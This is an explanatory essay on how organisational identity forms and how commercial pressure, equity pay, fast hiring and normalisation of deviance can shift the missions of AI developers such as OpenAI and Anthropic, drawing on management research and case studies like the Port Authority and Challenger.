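# How AI developers' organisational identities form and change under commercial pressure

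## What an organisational identity is and how a firm acquires one

An organisation's identity is its members' shared answer to the question of who they are as an organisation. Researchers have used the idea since the mid-1980s, largely to explain why some organisations reject profitable changes and why others end up doing things their own staff would once have called out of character. It bears on artificial intelligence (AI) because several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems first described themselves publicly as something other than an ordinary business. One began as a research charity and another as a safety laboratory. They have since taken money from investors, won paying customers and come to depend on a few suppliers of computing power. Arguments about whether these companies have betrayed their identities tend to stay unresolved until someone specifies what the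 identity was and what would count as a change in it.

### Central, distinctive, enduring

The usual definition of organisational identity comes from a 1985 book chapter by the organisation theorists Stuart Albert and David Whetten. The podcast Talking About Organizations, in *Organizational Identity*, summarises it as three types of claim about an organisation, covering its central character, what sets it apart from other organisations, and its continuity with its past. Whetten tightened the criteria in 2006. An attribute is central if the organisation's history would have gone differently without it, distinctive if members use it to tell their organisation apart from others, and enduring if it is deeply rooted in the organisation's past, often so deeply that members treat it as close to sacred.

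Each criterion is easy to apply to an AI company. Concern about safety is central to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because former staff of the rival developer OpenAI founded the company in 2021 over that concern; take it away and there is no Anthropic. OpenAI's legal form was distinctive when it launched in 2015 as a nonprofit, since the best-known AI laboratories of the day belonged to companies such as Google. For endurance, take the principles on AI that Google published in 2018, which listed uses the company would not pursue, weapons among them. The list carried no expiry date, and employees could fairly read it as a statement of what sort of company they worked for and would go on working for. (Endurance is the awkward criterion of the set. A company can claim it on the first day, but the evidence only comes in years later.)

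An attribute can meet one criterion for organisational identity without meeting another. For example, every AI developer cares about making capable models, so that goal is central to all of them but doesn't distinguish one from another.

People also confuse an organisation's identity with its image, culture, mission and strategy. Its *image* is how outsiders see it, or how its members believe outsiders see it. Its *culture* is its members' working habits and assumptions, many of them unspoken. Its *mission* is the purpose it states, and its *strategy* is its plan for competing. All of these can differ from one another. Suppose a laboratory's mission is to make AI benefit everyone, its strategy is to sell coding tools to large firms, its culture is long hours and blunt argument, and newspapers portray it as reckless, while its staff see themselves as careful and their industry as careless.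 Only the staff's view of themselves is the laboratory's identity. The newspaper coverage will probably bother them a great deal.

An *identity claim* is a public statement by an organisation of what it is or will never do, such as a charter, a set of principles or a founders' letter. Claims are the part of an identity that outsiders can read, but members may not believe them, and much of what members do believe is never written down. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Escaping the Identity Trap* likens an organisation's identity to the story a person develops, often unconsciously, about who they are. It argues that identity can be the main limit on a company's ability to adapt, and that the standard explanations of failed corporate transformations, such as sunk costs, routines and office politics, leave this out.

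### Binding claims or shifting meanings

Researchers agree more on the definition of organisational identity than on what kind of thing an organisational identity is. One camp, which includes Whetten's 2006 restatement, treats it as a set of commitments that bind the organisation once it has made them, much as a promise binds a person. Jacobs, Christe-Zeyse and colleagues (2008), who compare the two camps, describe identity claims on this view as lasting, changing rarely and never easily.

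The other camp looks at what members take the claims to mean. Gioia, Schultz and Corley (2000), in *Organizational identity, image, and adaptive instability*, argued that "enduring" was the wrong word for identity. Identity and image continually affect each other, because members compare how outsiders see them with how they see themselves, and adjust. This makes identity relatively fluid, which in their view helps an organisation to change rather than destabilising it. The labels can stay the same while their meaning changes. A laboratory could call itself "open" in both its first year and its tenth, but mean at first that it publishes its source code and later that it offers a free chatbot.

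The disagreement is narrower than it looks because, as Jacobs and colleagues point out, the second camp does not deny that formal claims last. It says that interpretations of those claims are malleable and that members renegotiate them from time to time. The question is therefore whether the formal claims keep the organisation from changing, or whether it changes while their wording stays the same.

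Whether claims bind or meanings drift should become visible when a company does something its charter seems to forbid. If claims bind, members should notice and call it a violation, leaders should either back off or change the text openly and after a fight, and this should not happen often. If meanings drift, the text should stay the same, and staff should sincerely read it as allowing the act, though they would not have read it that way five years earlier. Telling the two apart requires dated documents and testimony recorded at the time, because people revise their memories of what they used to believe. Staff may also not believe the new reading at all, in which case practice no longer follows the text, but outsiders can mistake this for drift.

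### How an identity forms

*Forging an Identity* (2010) provides the closest look at how an organisational identity begins. Gioia, Price and colleagues studied the founding of a college in the United States using an "insider-outsider" approach, which combines the views of a member of the organisation and outside researchers. Of the eight processes they identified, four happened roughly in order. Founders first articulated a vision. Members then experienced a "meanings void", in which they could not yet say what the organisation was, although it had a name and a purpose. They began to fill this void by contrasting the college with organisations they already knew, and eventually converged on an identity that most of them could accept.

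The other four processes recurred along the way. Members negotiated over identity claims. They tried to attain "optimal distinctiveness", which means being similar enough to other colleges to be recognised as one and different enough to be worth joining. They performed "liminal" actions, which are provisional steps a group takes while it is between one state and another. They also absorbed feedback from outsiders that made the college look legitimate. Gioia and colleagues concluded that the processes described by the two camps were both at work, and that each helped to produce the other. That seems right as a description of a founding, when people are writing the claims and working out what they mean in the same months. It is less informative about a twenty-year-old organisation whose founders have left.

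Translated to a company, the sequence runs roughly as follows.

A firm's identity starts with what its founders believe, and usually with something they have seen elsewhere and want to copy or avoid. *Designing and Leading the Entrepreneurial Organization*, a set of MIT Sloan School of Management course slides about a Stanford research project, quotes founders and executives interviewed in Silicon Valley in the 1990s. One credited Hewlett-Packard with teaching him to run a company like a family, and remembered Bill Hewlett flipping hamburgers at the picnic. Another wanted to avoid "consensus management" because it slowed down development. The founders of AI developers often had a specific rival in mind: Google for OpenAI's founders, and OpenAI for Anthropic's.

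The first employees founders hire matter more than later ones because there are so few of them, and because founders choose them partly for agreeing with the plan. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) helps explain why those early choices should stick. It draws on work by Baron and the economist David Kreps to give three reasons why a firm's ways of treating its people should settle into a consistent set. First, some practices are worthwhile only in combination. A firm that spends heavily on training, for example, gains more from screening applicants carefully and keeping the people it hires. Second, employees learn and remember a simple, consistent message more easily. Third, people more easily understand an employment relation that resembles one they already know, such as a family or a marketplace. The paper also suggests that founders may be consistent because holding contradictory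 beliefs is a strain, whether or not consistency helps the business.

Names and founding documents come at about the same time. They fix how the firm describes itself while only a few people have to agree, and everyone who joins later encounters that description as an established fact about the firm. OpenAI even put a claim about its identity in its name.

The last step is recognition, when journalists, job applicants, funders and regulators begin to treat the company as the kind of organisation it says it is, and members take that as confirmation. This recognition may not come. In *Identity Transitions via Subtle Adaptive Sensemaking*, Rerup, Gioia and Corley followed one organisation, under the pseudonym "Rebelient", for ten years from its founding to its end. Its identity changed several times as members came to see that they could not be the organisation they wanted to be, because groups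 inside and outside it expected different things of them. A company that answers to both idealistic researchers and investors is in a similar position.

### What happens when a firm changes its founders' model

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies is the largest body of evidence on how founders' ideas shape a technology firm. James Baron and Michael Hannan started it in 1994. According to the Stanford University News Service, three business students spent a summer interviewing key people at 100 high-technology start-ups in Silicon Valley, each less than ten years old with at least ten employees. The researchers added 75 firms the next year and later returned to both groups. They asked each firm's founder, chief executive and head of personnel about its history, and checked company documents and public records. In 1996 the median firm was 7.3 years old and had 89 employees, and a founder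 still ran 55% of the firms.

The interviewers asked, in effect, why people worked there, whom the firm tried to hire, and how anyone knew that employees were doing the right thing when nobody was looking. The team initially saw four types of answer and later settled on five.

| Founders' model | What keeps people | Whom the firm hires | What keeps work on track | Share of founders, MIT Sloan School of Management | Share of firms, MIT Sloan Management Review |
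|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | People with the skills needed now | Peers | 32% | 31% |
| Star | Challenging work | Exceptional long-term talent | Professional standards | 9% | 8% |
| Commitment | Emotional bonds with the group | People who fit the culture | Peers and culture | 13% | 7% |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | People with the skills needed now | Formal procedures | 7% | 5% |
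| Autocracy | Pay | People with the skills needed now | Direct supervision | 6% | 3% |

The two columns of shares differ most visibly on the commitment model. The first classes 33% of founders as hybrids. The second, from MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts*, covers 167 firms, 46% of which differed from every basic type on at least one dimension. The second count was probably stricter about firms that nearly matched a type. In both, only a minority of founders set out to build a firm on emotional bonds and cultural fit. A mission-driven AI laboratory most resembles this commitment model, with a good deal of the star model mixed in, given what such laboratories pay for talent.

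The founders' model had lasting effects. Baron and colleagues found that it shaped which personnel policies a firm adopted and when, and how soon the firm appointed its first full-time personnel manager. The model was also distinct from strategy. MIT Sloan School of Management reports that commitment firms tended to compete on marketing and service and star firms on innovation, but that firms with the engineering model were spread across all the strategies.

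Some firms changed their model. The share holding the bureaucratic model rose from 7% among founders to 20% among the chief executives in place when the team did its interviews. Change was most likely when a firm replaced its chief executive, and more likely in star and commitment firms than in others. Changing the model had bad effects on nearly every measure the team tried. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) showed in *Labor Pains* that it raised staff turnover, which then hurt the firm's performance. Departures were concentrated among the most senior employees, which the researchers attributed to "old guard disenchantment".

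Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, made the link with identity explicit. They predicted that changing a firm's employment model would do more damage than replacing its founder with an outside chief executive, because employees tie the model more closely to what the organisation is. The results matched their prediction. Both changes slowed growth in market value, but only changing the model appreciably raised the risk of failure. Rigoglioso (2007), in a summary for Stanford's business school, reports a threefold increase in failure and long-term stock valuations nearly six times lower among firms that changed their model.

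Those effects are large, but they deserve some suspicion because firms do not change their model at random. Hannan told Rigoglioso that such changes were often a way to cut costs, and founders and chief executives described switching to tighter controls under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short. A firm in that position is more likely to fail whatever its personnel policy. There were also few failures, at least at first, with 12 of some 175 firms having failed by December 2000. The finding about senior staff seems more reliable, since it is hard to see why a shortage of cash alone would drive out long-serving staff in particular, although they may have had better offers.

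Hannan thought that star and commitment models give a start-up its best chance, but that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better at scale. He saw the difficulty as switching from one to the other as a firm grows, which he considered dangerous.

### The Port Authority and the homeless

A single case is the easiest way to see how an organisation's identity guides what it does, and how its image can then change that identity. Jane Dutton and Janet Dukerich published the best-known case study in 1991, on the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey. This public agency, founded in 1921, runs bridges, tunnels, harbour facilities, three airports and a large bus terminal in Manhattan, and at the time it also ran the World Trade Center. Dutton and Dukerich interviewed managers and employees about the agency and about homelessness, and reconstructed how the agency had dealt with that issue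 from 1982 until their research ended in 1989.

Hollingsworth recounts in *Real World Case Study* that interviewees described the agency in fairly consistent terms. They saw it as a professional body with technical expertise, and emphatically not as a social services agency. They said it was ethically high-minded, provided superior transport services, and both worked for the good of the region and symbolised it. They also described it as a "fixer" that got things done and a family that had earned its employees' loyalty.

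In 1982 the number of homeless people in the bus terminal began to rise. Property prices had risen and many of Manhattan's cheap single-room hotels had closed. The agency had just finished enlarging and renovating the building, which made the newcomers more conspicuous. Managers treated them as a police matter, and the agency's own large police force used the city's law against loitering to remove them.

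By 1985 homeless people were also living in the airports and the World Trade Center, and facility managers had to set aside money for the problem. The aim was still to remove them, although the bus terminal's managers now looked for social services agencies that would take them in.

The Port Authority's approach to homelessness changed in 1987. New York City repealed the loitering law that year, and crack cocaine reached the city and put more people on the street. The agency's police union, in the middle of a contract dispute, gave the press unflattering stories, and the public began to ask whether the agency was evicting people inhumanely. The agency set up a central Homeless Project Team and paid for research. It now saw homelessness as a business problem with a moral side. In 1988 its leaders argued in public that the whole region was responsible for the problem, and they funded two drop-in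 centres, which they expected the city to run. When the city baulked, Port Authority staff grew resigned to doing the work themselves, and then began to feel rather heroic about it. By 1989 they saw the agency as a "quiet advocate" for the homeless and a model for other transport agencies.

The agency's identity first affected how managers saw the problem. Because they were sure they worked for a technical agency and not a social service, they saw a man asleep in a terminal as a matter for the police. Hollingsworth cites the communication scholars Cheney and Christensen for the general point that identity strongly affects which problems leaders notice and how they handle them. The agency's image mattered later, when stories spread about cruel evictions. Such stories would have annoyed any agency, but people at this one thought of themselves as highly ethical and could not easily reconcile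 that with what they heard.

Once the city took away the legal tool and the number of homeless people grew, the agency had to do something new, whatever it thought of itself. Those pressures explain the timing of its response but not the choice it made. It could have lobbied for a new law, or only made its buildings less comfortable to sleep in. Instead, it took on work that its staff had defined themselves by not doing. They made sense of that work in the terms they already had: they saw themselves as people who fix things, and the agency as a symbol of the region that should look after it.

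The Port Authority case supports Gioia's camp somewhat more than Whetten's. The list of traits hardly changed, but what those traits meant in practice changed a great deal, without anyone rewriting a charter. Someone in Whetten's camp could reply that the old traits limited the change, because staff accepted the new role only once they could describe it as a version of the old one. Both readings fit the evidence, and a single case that relies so heavily on what employees told researchers cannot settle which is right. The Port Authority also had no shareholders and no rival bus terminal nearby. Investors might change a company's identity faster than bad press changed the Port Authority's, or in a different direction.

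### Whether identity is only public relations

A sceptic will say that all this takes company talk far too seriously. Phrases about humanity are easy to write, and they help firms recruit staff and reassure regulators. If a firm behaves like any other profit-seeking firm whenever money is at stake, its identity doesn't explain its behaviour, and a researcher who studies its charter is studying its marketing.

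Reading charters cannot answer this objection, because a sincere firm and an insincere one would publish the same charter. The Stanford results help a little. Senior people left when firms dropped their founders' model, so at least some employees had taken it seriously enough to act on it. But that model was how the firm hired, paid and supervised people every day, not just a statement on a website.

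A better answer is to look for a *costly test*, a situation where keeping a commitment would lose the firm money, customers, staff or competitive position. Suppose two developers both promise never to sell a certain kind of system to a certain kind of buyer. Until such a buyer appears, we can't learn anything about either firm from its promise. Then a buyer offers each of them a contract worth a tenth of its revenue. One developer refuses, while the other signs and publishes an explanation of why it had never meant to rule out this kind of sale. Their responses are evidence of how committed each firm is to its promise.

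The test should measure what the firm's leaders could have expected to lose by refusing, after counting any recruits and customers the refusal would win over. A firm that gives way may still have had a real commitment, outweighed by a bigger worry such as staying in business. One would then expect signs of a struggle, such as leaders giving up something before they yielded, or staff objecting in public or resigning. A firm may also never face a test because it worded its promise so loosely that nothing could break it, which is common and should count against the claim that the commitment is real. When observers say that a firm has suffered *mission drift*, a perceived break between what it does and what it says it is, it helps to ask which test of this kind they have in mind, because sometimes there is none.

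### Legal forms and the price of the frontier

An identity claim has more force when it has legal backing, and AI developers have used two American legal forms to provide it. A *nonprofit* is a corporation without owners, so it has no shares to sell. It may charge for its services, run a surplus and own a for-profit company, but it may not pay the surplus out to its founders, directors or backers. It must use its assets for its stated purpose, and state attorneys general can intervene if it does not.

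A *public benefit corporation* is a for-profit company with shareholders, and it can pay dividends and list on a stock exchange. The difference from an ordinary company lies in the duty of its directors, who must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose written into the company's charter and against the interests of the people whom its conduct affects. The form protects a board that gives up some profit for the sake of the purpose. It does much less to compel a board to do so. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue over the balancing, and a majority vote of the shareholders can turn the company back into an ordinary one. (A "certified B Corp" is something else, a label that a private organisation awards.)

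The choice of legal form matters most for a *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Training such a model takes huge numbers of specialised chips running for weeks or months, the electricity to power them, and researchers whom rivals also want to hire. The developer pays for all of it before the model earns anything, and by the time it does, the developer is usually paying for a larger one. In March 2025 OpenAI announced that it was raising $40 billion from investors in a single funding round. Hardly any donor could give that much, and donors get no financial return. Investors can provide it, but they want shares in exchange, and a nonprofit has none to give them.

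## How commercial pressure changes a mission

A company that sells shares to investors may, after some years, do things its founders would have refused to do. The sale does not oblige it to give up its mission, and its leaders may never have decided to do so. Researchers first studied this mission drift mainly in *hybrid organisations*, which pursue both a social mission and commercial income, and they usually treated it as a sign of bad management.

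### What counts as drift, and where it comes from

Grimes, Williams and Zhao (2019), in *Anchors Aweigh*, extended the idea to organisations of every kind. They define drift as a break that audiences perceive between an organisation's actions and its image among outsiders, so whether an organisation has drifted depends on the audience. By this definition, a laboratory that secretly stopped testing its models for dangerous abilities would not have drifted until someone outside found out. Another laboratory could follow its founders' original plan and still appear to drift because the public had misunderstood that plan. Complaints about drift are therefore good evidence of a company's image but weaker evidence of its conduct.

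Grimes and colleagues trace mission drift to "values-based complexity". An organisation faces many values at once, both among its own members and in the world around it, and these may conflict and keep changing. Even a routine administrative purchase can add to the complexity. Grimes and colleagues cite research on American liberal arts colleges that adopted systems for managing enrolment, which introduced market values that clashed with the colleges' older ideas about teaching.

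The organisation's response depends partly on how closely its leaders attend to these conflicts, which Grimes and colleagues call *mindfulness*. Attentive leaders coordinate a change of course, while under inattentive ones each department improvises. Their example is Nike in the 1990s, whose leaders were only loosely involved in the supply-chain decisions that activists attacked. The response also depends on *resource discretion*, the leaders' freedom to decide where money and people go. Grimes and colleagues expect a U-shaped relationship, in which organisations with either very little discretion or a great deal are likely to change something at the core of the business, such as what they sell or to whom. Those with very little must please whoever holds the money, and those with a great deal can pursue risky ventures, such as America Online's $165 billion purchase of Time Warner when its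 own share price was at a record high. An organisation with roughly the resources it needs tends to keep its main business and make smaller adjustments around it.

A frontier developer can be at both ends of this curve at once, with billions of dollars in new capital and one or two companies supplying all its computing. The theory predicts change at the core in either case. That is plausible, but it means we could not tell from such a change whether dependence or abundance caused it.

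Mission drift can be coordinated or uncoordinated, and can affect the core of the business or its periphery. Grimes and colleagues argue that coordination mainly affects whether audiences still find the organisation authentic. When Google moved from search into robotics, health and biotechnology, people mostly saw this as deliberate expansion. General Motors let Chevrolet sell cars priced above its premium Cadillacs, and its brands stopped meaning anything to people. Whether the change is core or peripheral mainly affects whether the organisation seems responsive to a changing world. Netflix changed the core of its business when it began making its own programmes. The clothing company Liz Claiborne, by contrast, responded to the decline of formal office wear with piecemeal initiatives, and its performance fell.

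This is why they think some drift is useful adaptation. An organisation that never departs from its image may end up like the video rental chain Blockbuster, which began noticing the shift towards online media in 1999 but did not start renting DVDs online until 2004. However, they leave open whether drift that helps an organisation also helps society, which is the more important question for AI developers. A safety laboratory that became excellent at selling office software would have adapted well, but this would not help the people who had counted on its safety work.

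Organisations also try to repair the damage that drift does to their image. Grimes and colleagues call this "mission work". They expect leaders to start with words, by playing down a change or arguing that it fits the existing mission, and to alter how the organisation runs only if words fail. Nike eventually published a code of conduct and details of its suppliers. Disney released films for older audiences under a separate label, Touchstone. Identity can therefore change without a plan, as people act first, audiences object, and leaders then revise the organisation's account of itself to match what it already does.

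Grimes and colleagues illustrated these propositions with examples but did not test them. The examples also rely on hindsight. Netflix's change looks responsive and America Online's looks undisciplined because only Netflix's worked.

### Whether an organisation has one mission

A year later, Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, objected that the theory of drift lacked a theory of mission. They wrote that Grimes and colleagues had complained that researchers neglect the concept, but had then assumed that every organisation has a single clear purpose which everyone important to it accepts. Because most organisations have several purposes, Varendh-Mansson and colleagues proposed distinguishing organisations with a *singular* mission from those with *segregated* missions, which different units pursue separately, and those with *integrated* missions, which the organisation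 tries to combine.

Whether an organisation is segregated or integrated changes what drift means. In a segregated organisation, different audiences deal with different units, so one may see a decision as faithful to the mission while another sees it as a betrayal. In an integrated one, it can be unclear what to measure drift against. Their example is a nanotechnology start-up that puts more money into basic research, which might be drifting away from selling products or might be investing in better ones. AI developers often have this problem. If a company holds that it must build leading models to do useful safety research, whether spending more on those models is drift or part of the plan depends on whether one accepts that belief.

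Grimes and colleagues treat conflicting values as the source of mission drift. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues reply that an organisation with several goals may need those conflicts, because people who care about each goal stop any one of them from crowding out the rest. On this view, an AI laboratory where safety researchers and salespeople constantly argue is healthier than one where they have stopped arguing. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues also doubt that audiences forgive deliberate change more readily than accidental change, because they take research on violated expectations to suggest that people overlook accidents and punish clear, intentional departures. They also worry that calling a deliberate change "drift" erases the difference between drift and strategy, since earlier researchers had used the word for slow change that people recognise only afterwards.

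In *Beyond hybridity*, Grimes, Williams and Zhao answered that their original article had already dealt with the main criticism and gone beyond its critics' assumptions about organisations with several missions. As their title indicates, they argued that all organisations face complex values, whether or not they count as hybrids.

That is a fair defence of the theory's scope. It helps less in deciding whether a particular company has drifted, because one still has to say which of its goals is at issue and who had reason to expect what. The dispute about deliberate change seems to me empirical, and neither side seems to have settled it. The answer could well differ between customers, who may care only about the product, and employees, who joined for the mission.

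### Amoral drift

Grimes and colleagues explain when an organisation is liable to drift, but say less about how financial pressure leads to a particular decision. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2017) offer one mechanism in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. They assume that shareholders have consciences, and ask why their company might still behave as though they had none.

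Whether shareholders let a company abandon its mission can depend on how responsible each of them feels for the outcome. For example, a company might forgo some profit to avoid harming people. A bidder then offers to buy it, end that policy and pay shareholders $10 a share more than they could otherwise get. An investor with one share dislikes the harm enough that she would give $1,000 to prevent it, but there are so many shareholders that her chance of deciding the outcome is only 1 in 100,000. In her decision, the harm therefore counts for only $1,000 ÷ 100,000, or one cent. She would gain $10 from the offer, so she sells.

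As an illustration, if 100,000 people in her position all reason this way, they gain $1 million in total and cause a harm that they would together have paid $100 million to prevent. She would refuse if her chance of deciding the outcome were above 1 in 100, which is why a company with a few large owners is less exposed to this problem.

Even without a bidder, directors who want to keep control can see that a restrained company is an attractive takeover target, and so drop the restraint themselves. Many also believe that the law requires them to maximize shareholder value. The result is *amoral drift*, the tendency of a firm with dispersed shareholders to move towards pure profit-seeking even if most of those shareholders have other values. Hart and Zingales had already warned in *Should a Company Pursue Shareholder Value?* (2016), an early version of the paper, that public companies may come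 to behave less ethically over time.

One proposal is to let shareholders vote on company policy. Without a vote, an investor who wants restraint must give up a certain $10 for a tiny chance of preventing $1,000 of harm. With a vote, she loses the $10 only if her vote decides the outcome, and in that case she also prevents the harm. She can therefore compare $10 with $1,000 and vote for restraint.

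The mechanism depends on dispersed owners and publicly traded shares, and the leading AI start-ups grew without either. It applies to them more directly once they list on a stock exchange. Until then, the pressure must come from other sources.

### Dependence on suppliers and staff

Researchers use the term *resource dependence* for the idea that an organisation tends to serve whoever controls a resource it cannot do without. The supplier need not demand anything, because managers who know that the supplier could stop their work will drop some proposals before the supplier hears of them. This makes the influence hard to document.

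*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies the idea of amoral drift to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies designed their governance to protect the board from shareholders. But they paid their employees and computing suppliers partly in equity, because start-ups have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them. The chapter calls these employees and suppliers "superstakeholders" because they want profit, as shareholders do, and can also cripple the company by leaving.

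Equity changes what employees want from the company. An engineer paid only a salary has reason to prefer a stable employer, since she could lose her job if a risky strategy failed and would not earn more if it succeeded. A large block of shares gives her reason to favour the risk. An employee share sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Computing suppliers have similar interests and even more power. Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reportedly consisted of credits for its cloud services, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

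The main evidence for this account comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's staff and Microsoft got Altman reinstated after the nonprofit board had dismissed him. The episode fits the account well, although the chapter's description of what went on inside the company is speculative by its own admission. Staff could have backed Altman because they had money at stake, trusted him, or thought the board had behaved badly, and the outcome would have looked the same from outside. It is harder to doubt that the board depended on the employees, since it could not run the company without them, whatever their motives were.

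### Dilution by hiring

A company can also change without anyone putting pressure on its leaders, simply by growing. Suppose its headcount grows by a fraction *g* each year, after replacing leavers, and a fraction *a* of existing staff leaves each year. After *t* years, (1 − *a*)^*t* of the original staff remain, in a company (1 + *g*)^*t* times its original size. The share of staff who have served at least *t* years is therefore

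((1 − *a*) / (1 + *g*))^*t*.

If a company doubles in size every year while 10% of its staff leave, the original staff make up 45% of the company after one year and about 9% after three. Growth causes most of this decline. If nobody left, the three-year figure would still be only 12.5%, whereas with 20% annual growth and the same departure rate it would be 42%. A firm of 100 people that doubles in a year while losing ten must hire 110, so most of the people who could explain to a newcomer how the firm does things are newcomers themselves.

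The formula counts employees but does not measure their influence. Founders and early employees usually hold the senior posts, and newcomers may care about the mission as much as they do. On the other hand, the formula assumes that early staff leave at the same rate as everyone else, whereas the Stanford research on start-ups found that long-serving employees were the most likely to leave when a firm changed its founders' model. If 30% of early staff left each year while the company doubled in size annually, only about 4% of staff after three years would have been there from the start. The mix of applicants also changes as a company grows, because a small laboratory with uncertain prospects attracts people who believe in it, while fame and valuable shares attract many others.

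### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of *normalisation of deviance* in her 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but they and their managers took each safe return as further evidence that the erosion was acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer argued that cold weather might make the seals fail. Although the rule had once been that a launch must be proven safe, by then the engineers had to prove that this one was unsafe.

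In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the Challenger launch sincerely thought it was safe and had followed procedure. An AI laboratory could lower its safety standards in the same way. Suppose it requires three weeks of safety tests before each release, but a rival launches a product and it cuts the tests to two weeks as a one-time exception. Nothing bad happens, so two weeks becomes the standard from which it makes the next exception. After several rounds, its staff still sincerely describe themselves as careful people who test everything.

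Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that this is a real danger at today's frontier developers. They take four conditions from the literature on disasters: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, an internal division of labour that keeps warnings from decision-makers, and oversight that gradually loses its independence. They illustrate these with *Challenger*, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. Operators at Three Mile Island had got used to handling small faults informally without reporting them. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the regulator's behalf, and Barkett and colleagues see a close parallel in AI developers that write, run and enforce their own safety policies.

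As evidence about AI developers, the paper is weak, and it is candid about this. Barkett and colleagues write that "consistency is not proof" and call their contribution mainly conceptual. All three cases are disasters, so they cannot show how often organisations under the same pressures avoid one. Resignations by safety researchers and repeated revisions of safety policies fit the theory, but they would also fit a company learning as it goes. AI developers are more aware of the risks than NASA was, too. (Awareness may be less protection than it seems. People who think of carefulness as part of who they are could be slow to notice that their standard of care has moved.)

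The paper's most useful contribution is a test of why a company revises its safety policy. If the company is learning, revisions should follow new information about safety. If it is normalising deviance, they should follow competitive events and make the policy more permissive. The test is hard to apply because rivals release models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a release, and a rival's release can itself provide information about safety. The test will work best on revisions for which the company gave reasons at the time.

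### The less careful rival

A company's safety mission can also become a reason to give in to commercial pressure. Executives may argue that if they hold back, a less careful company will take the business, so they will prevent no harm and will lose influence over the technology. An executive who believes this can break a safety commitment in the name of safety. The argument has a basis in fact, since less careful competitors do exist, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that employees and investors who doubt the risks of AI can take their labour and money to companies with fewer scruples.

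The argument's validity depends largely on two quantities. The first, *r*, is the share of the forgone business that the rival picks up. The second, *k*, is the harm the rival does per sale, as a multiple of the harm the careful company would have done. Holding back makes things worse only if *r* × *k* is greater than 1. If a rival picks up 80% of the business and does one and a half times as much harm per sale, total harm rises by a fifth. If the same rival picks up only half, total harm falls by a quarter. Executives who use the argument tend to speak as though the rival would pick up all of the business (*r* = 1). That is more likely when several firms already sell the product than when only the leading firm can make it.

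The argument that a less careful rival would do the same thing anyway leaves out the effect of restraint on other people. A refusal may give a regulator a precedent or embarrass a rival into matching it, though it may equally go unnoticed. The argument is dangerous because it has no natural stopping point. Some less careful rival nearly always exists, and two companies can each use the argument about the other. A company that makes this argument in good faith should be able to name in advance something it would refuse to do even if a rival were certain to do it.

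### What keeps a commitment in place

These pressures don't always change a company's mission. *Selective hiring* counters dilution. If a company hires people partly because they share its purpose, and has established staff train them, fast growth need not change what most members believe. But this slows recruitment, which hurts most when rivals are hiring from the same small pool. Selective hiring can also leave a company full of people who agree with one another, without the internal arguments that Varendh-Mansson and colleagues consider protective.

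A *mission lock* is a legal or contractual device meant to stop owners or managers from abandoning a mission. Hart and Zingales's options for a founder include charter provisions that forbid certain conduct, shares with extra votes and a board that shareholders cannot easily replace. Anthropic gives a separate class of shares to a trust that elects directors. These devices limit the power of shareholders, but do much less to limit the power of engineers who can resign or a supplier that can switch off the servers. Someone must also want to enforce them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes that shareholders might sue the trustees of Anthropic's trust for hurting profits, but are unlikely to sue them for letting a profitable risk go ahead.

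The chapter therefore considers changing what people earn. A company could grant staff more shares if it meets its safety goals and fewer if it doesn't. It could issue bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or take on cheap debt that turns into shares if it abandons its mission, diluting every existing owner's stake. Each idea needs a measure of safety that is hard to manipulate. The risks may also take decades to appear, and few engineers will wait that long for their pay. The number of investors who want such bonds is also limited.

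A *public promise* helps if breaking it would harm the developer, so it must be specific enough for outsiders to recognise a breach. "We will develop AI responsibly" is so vague that it offers almost no protection. If a developer promises "We will not release a model until an outside body has published its test results", journalists and employees can show when it has broken its word. The harm often comes from staff who can leave, because a developer can't quickly replace senior researchers. But staff can use this power for any purpose, and OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in opposition to a board that said it was acting for the mission.

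Customers who pay for a quality that a developer has committed to are perhaps the most dependable support for that commitment, because keeping it then earns money. A hospital, for example, may pay more for a model that admits uncertainty. But customers support only the qualities they value themselves. The hospital will pay for accurate answers about its patients, but it has much less reason to pay for research into dangers that would affect everyone.

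### Four outcomes

When a developer's commitment comes under commercial pressure, there are roughly four kinds of outcome. Suppose a developer has promised that outside experts will test every new model before release, and a rival is about to launch a competing product.

| Outcome | The words | The practice | An observable sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Unchanged | Follows the promise at a real cost | The developer delays its release until the testers finish |
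| Reinterpreted | Unchanged | Follows a new reading of the promise | The developer explains that "new model" excludes upgrades, and applies this consistently |
| Decoupled | Unchanged | Departs from the promise | Testers get access too late for their findings to affect the release |
| Abandoned | Withdrawn or openly overridden | No longer answers to the promise | A new version of the policy omits the sentence |

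A commitment counts as *kept* only if the developer has honoured it when doing so meant giving something up, so delaying a release doesn't count if the release was going to be late anyway.

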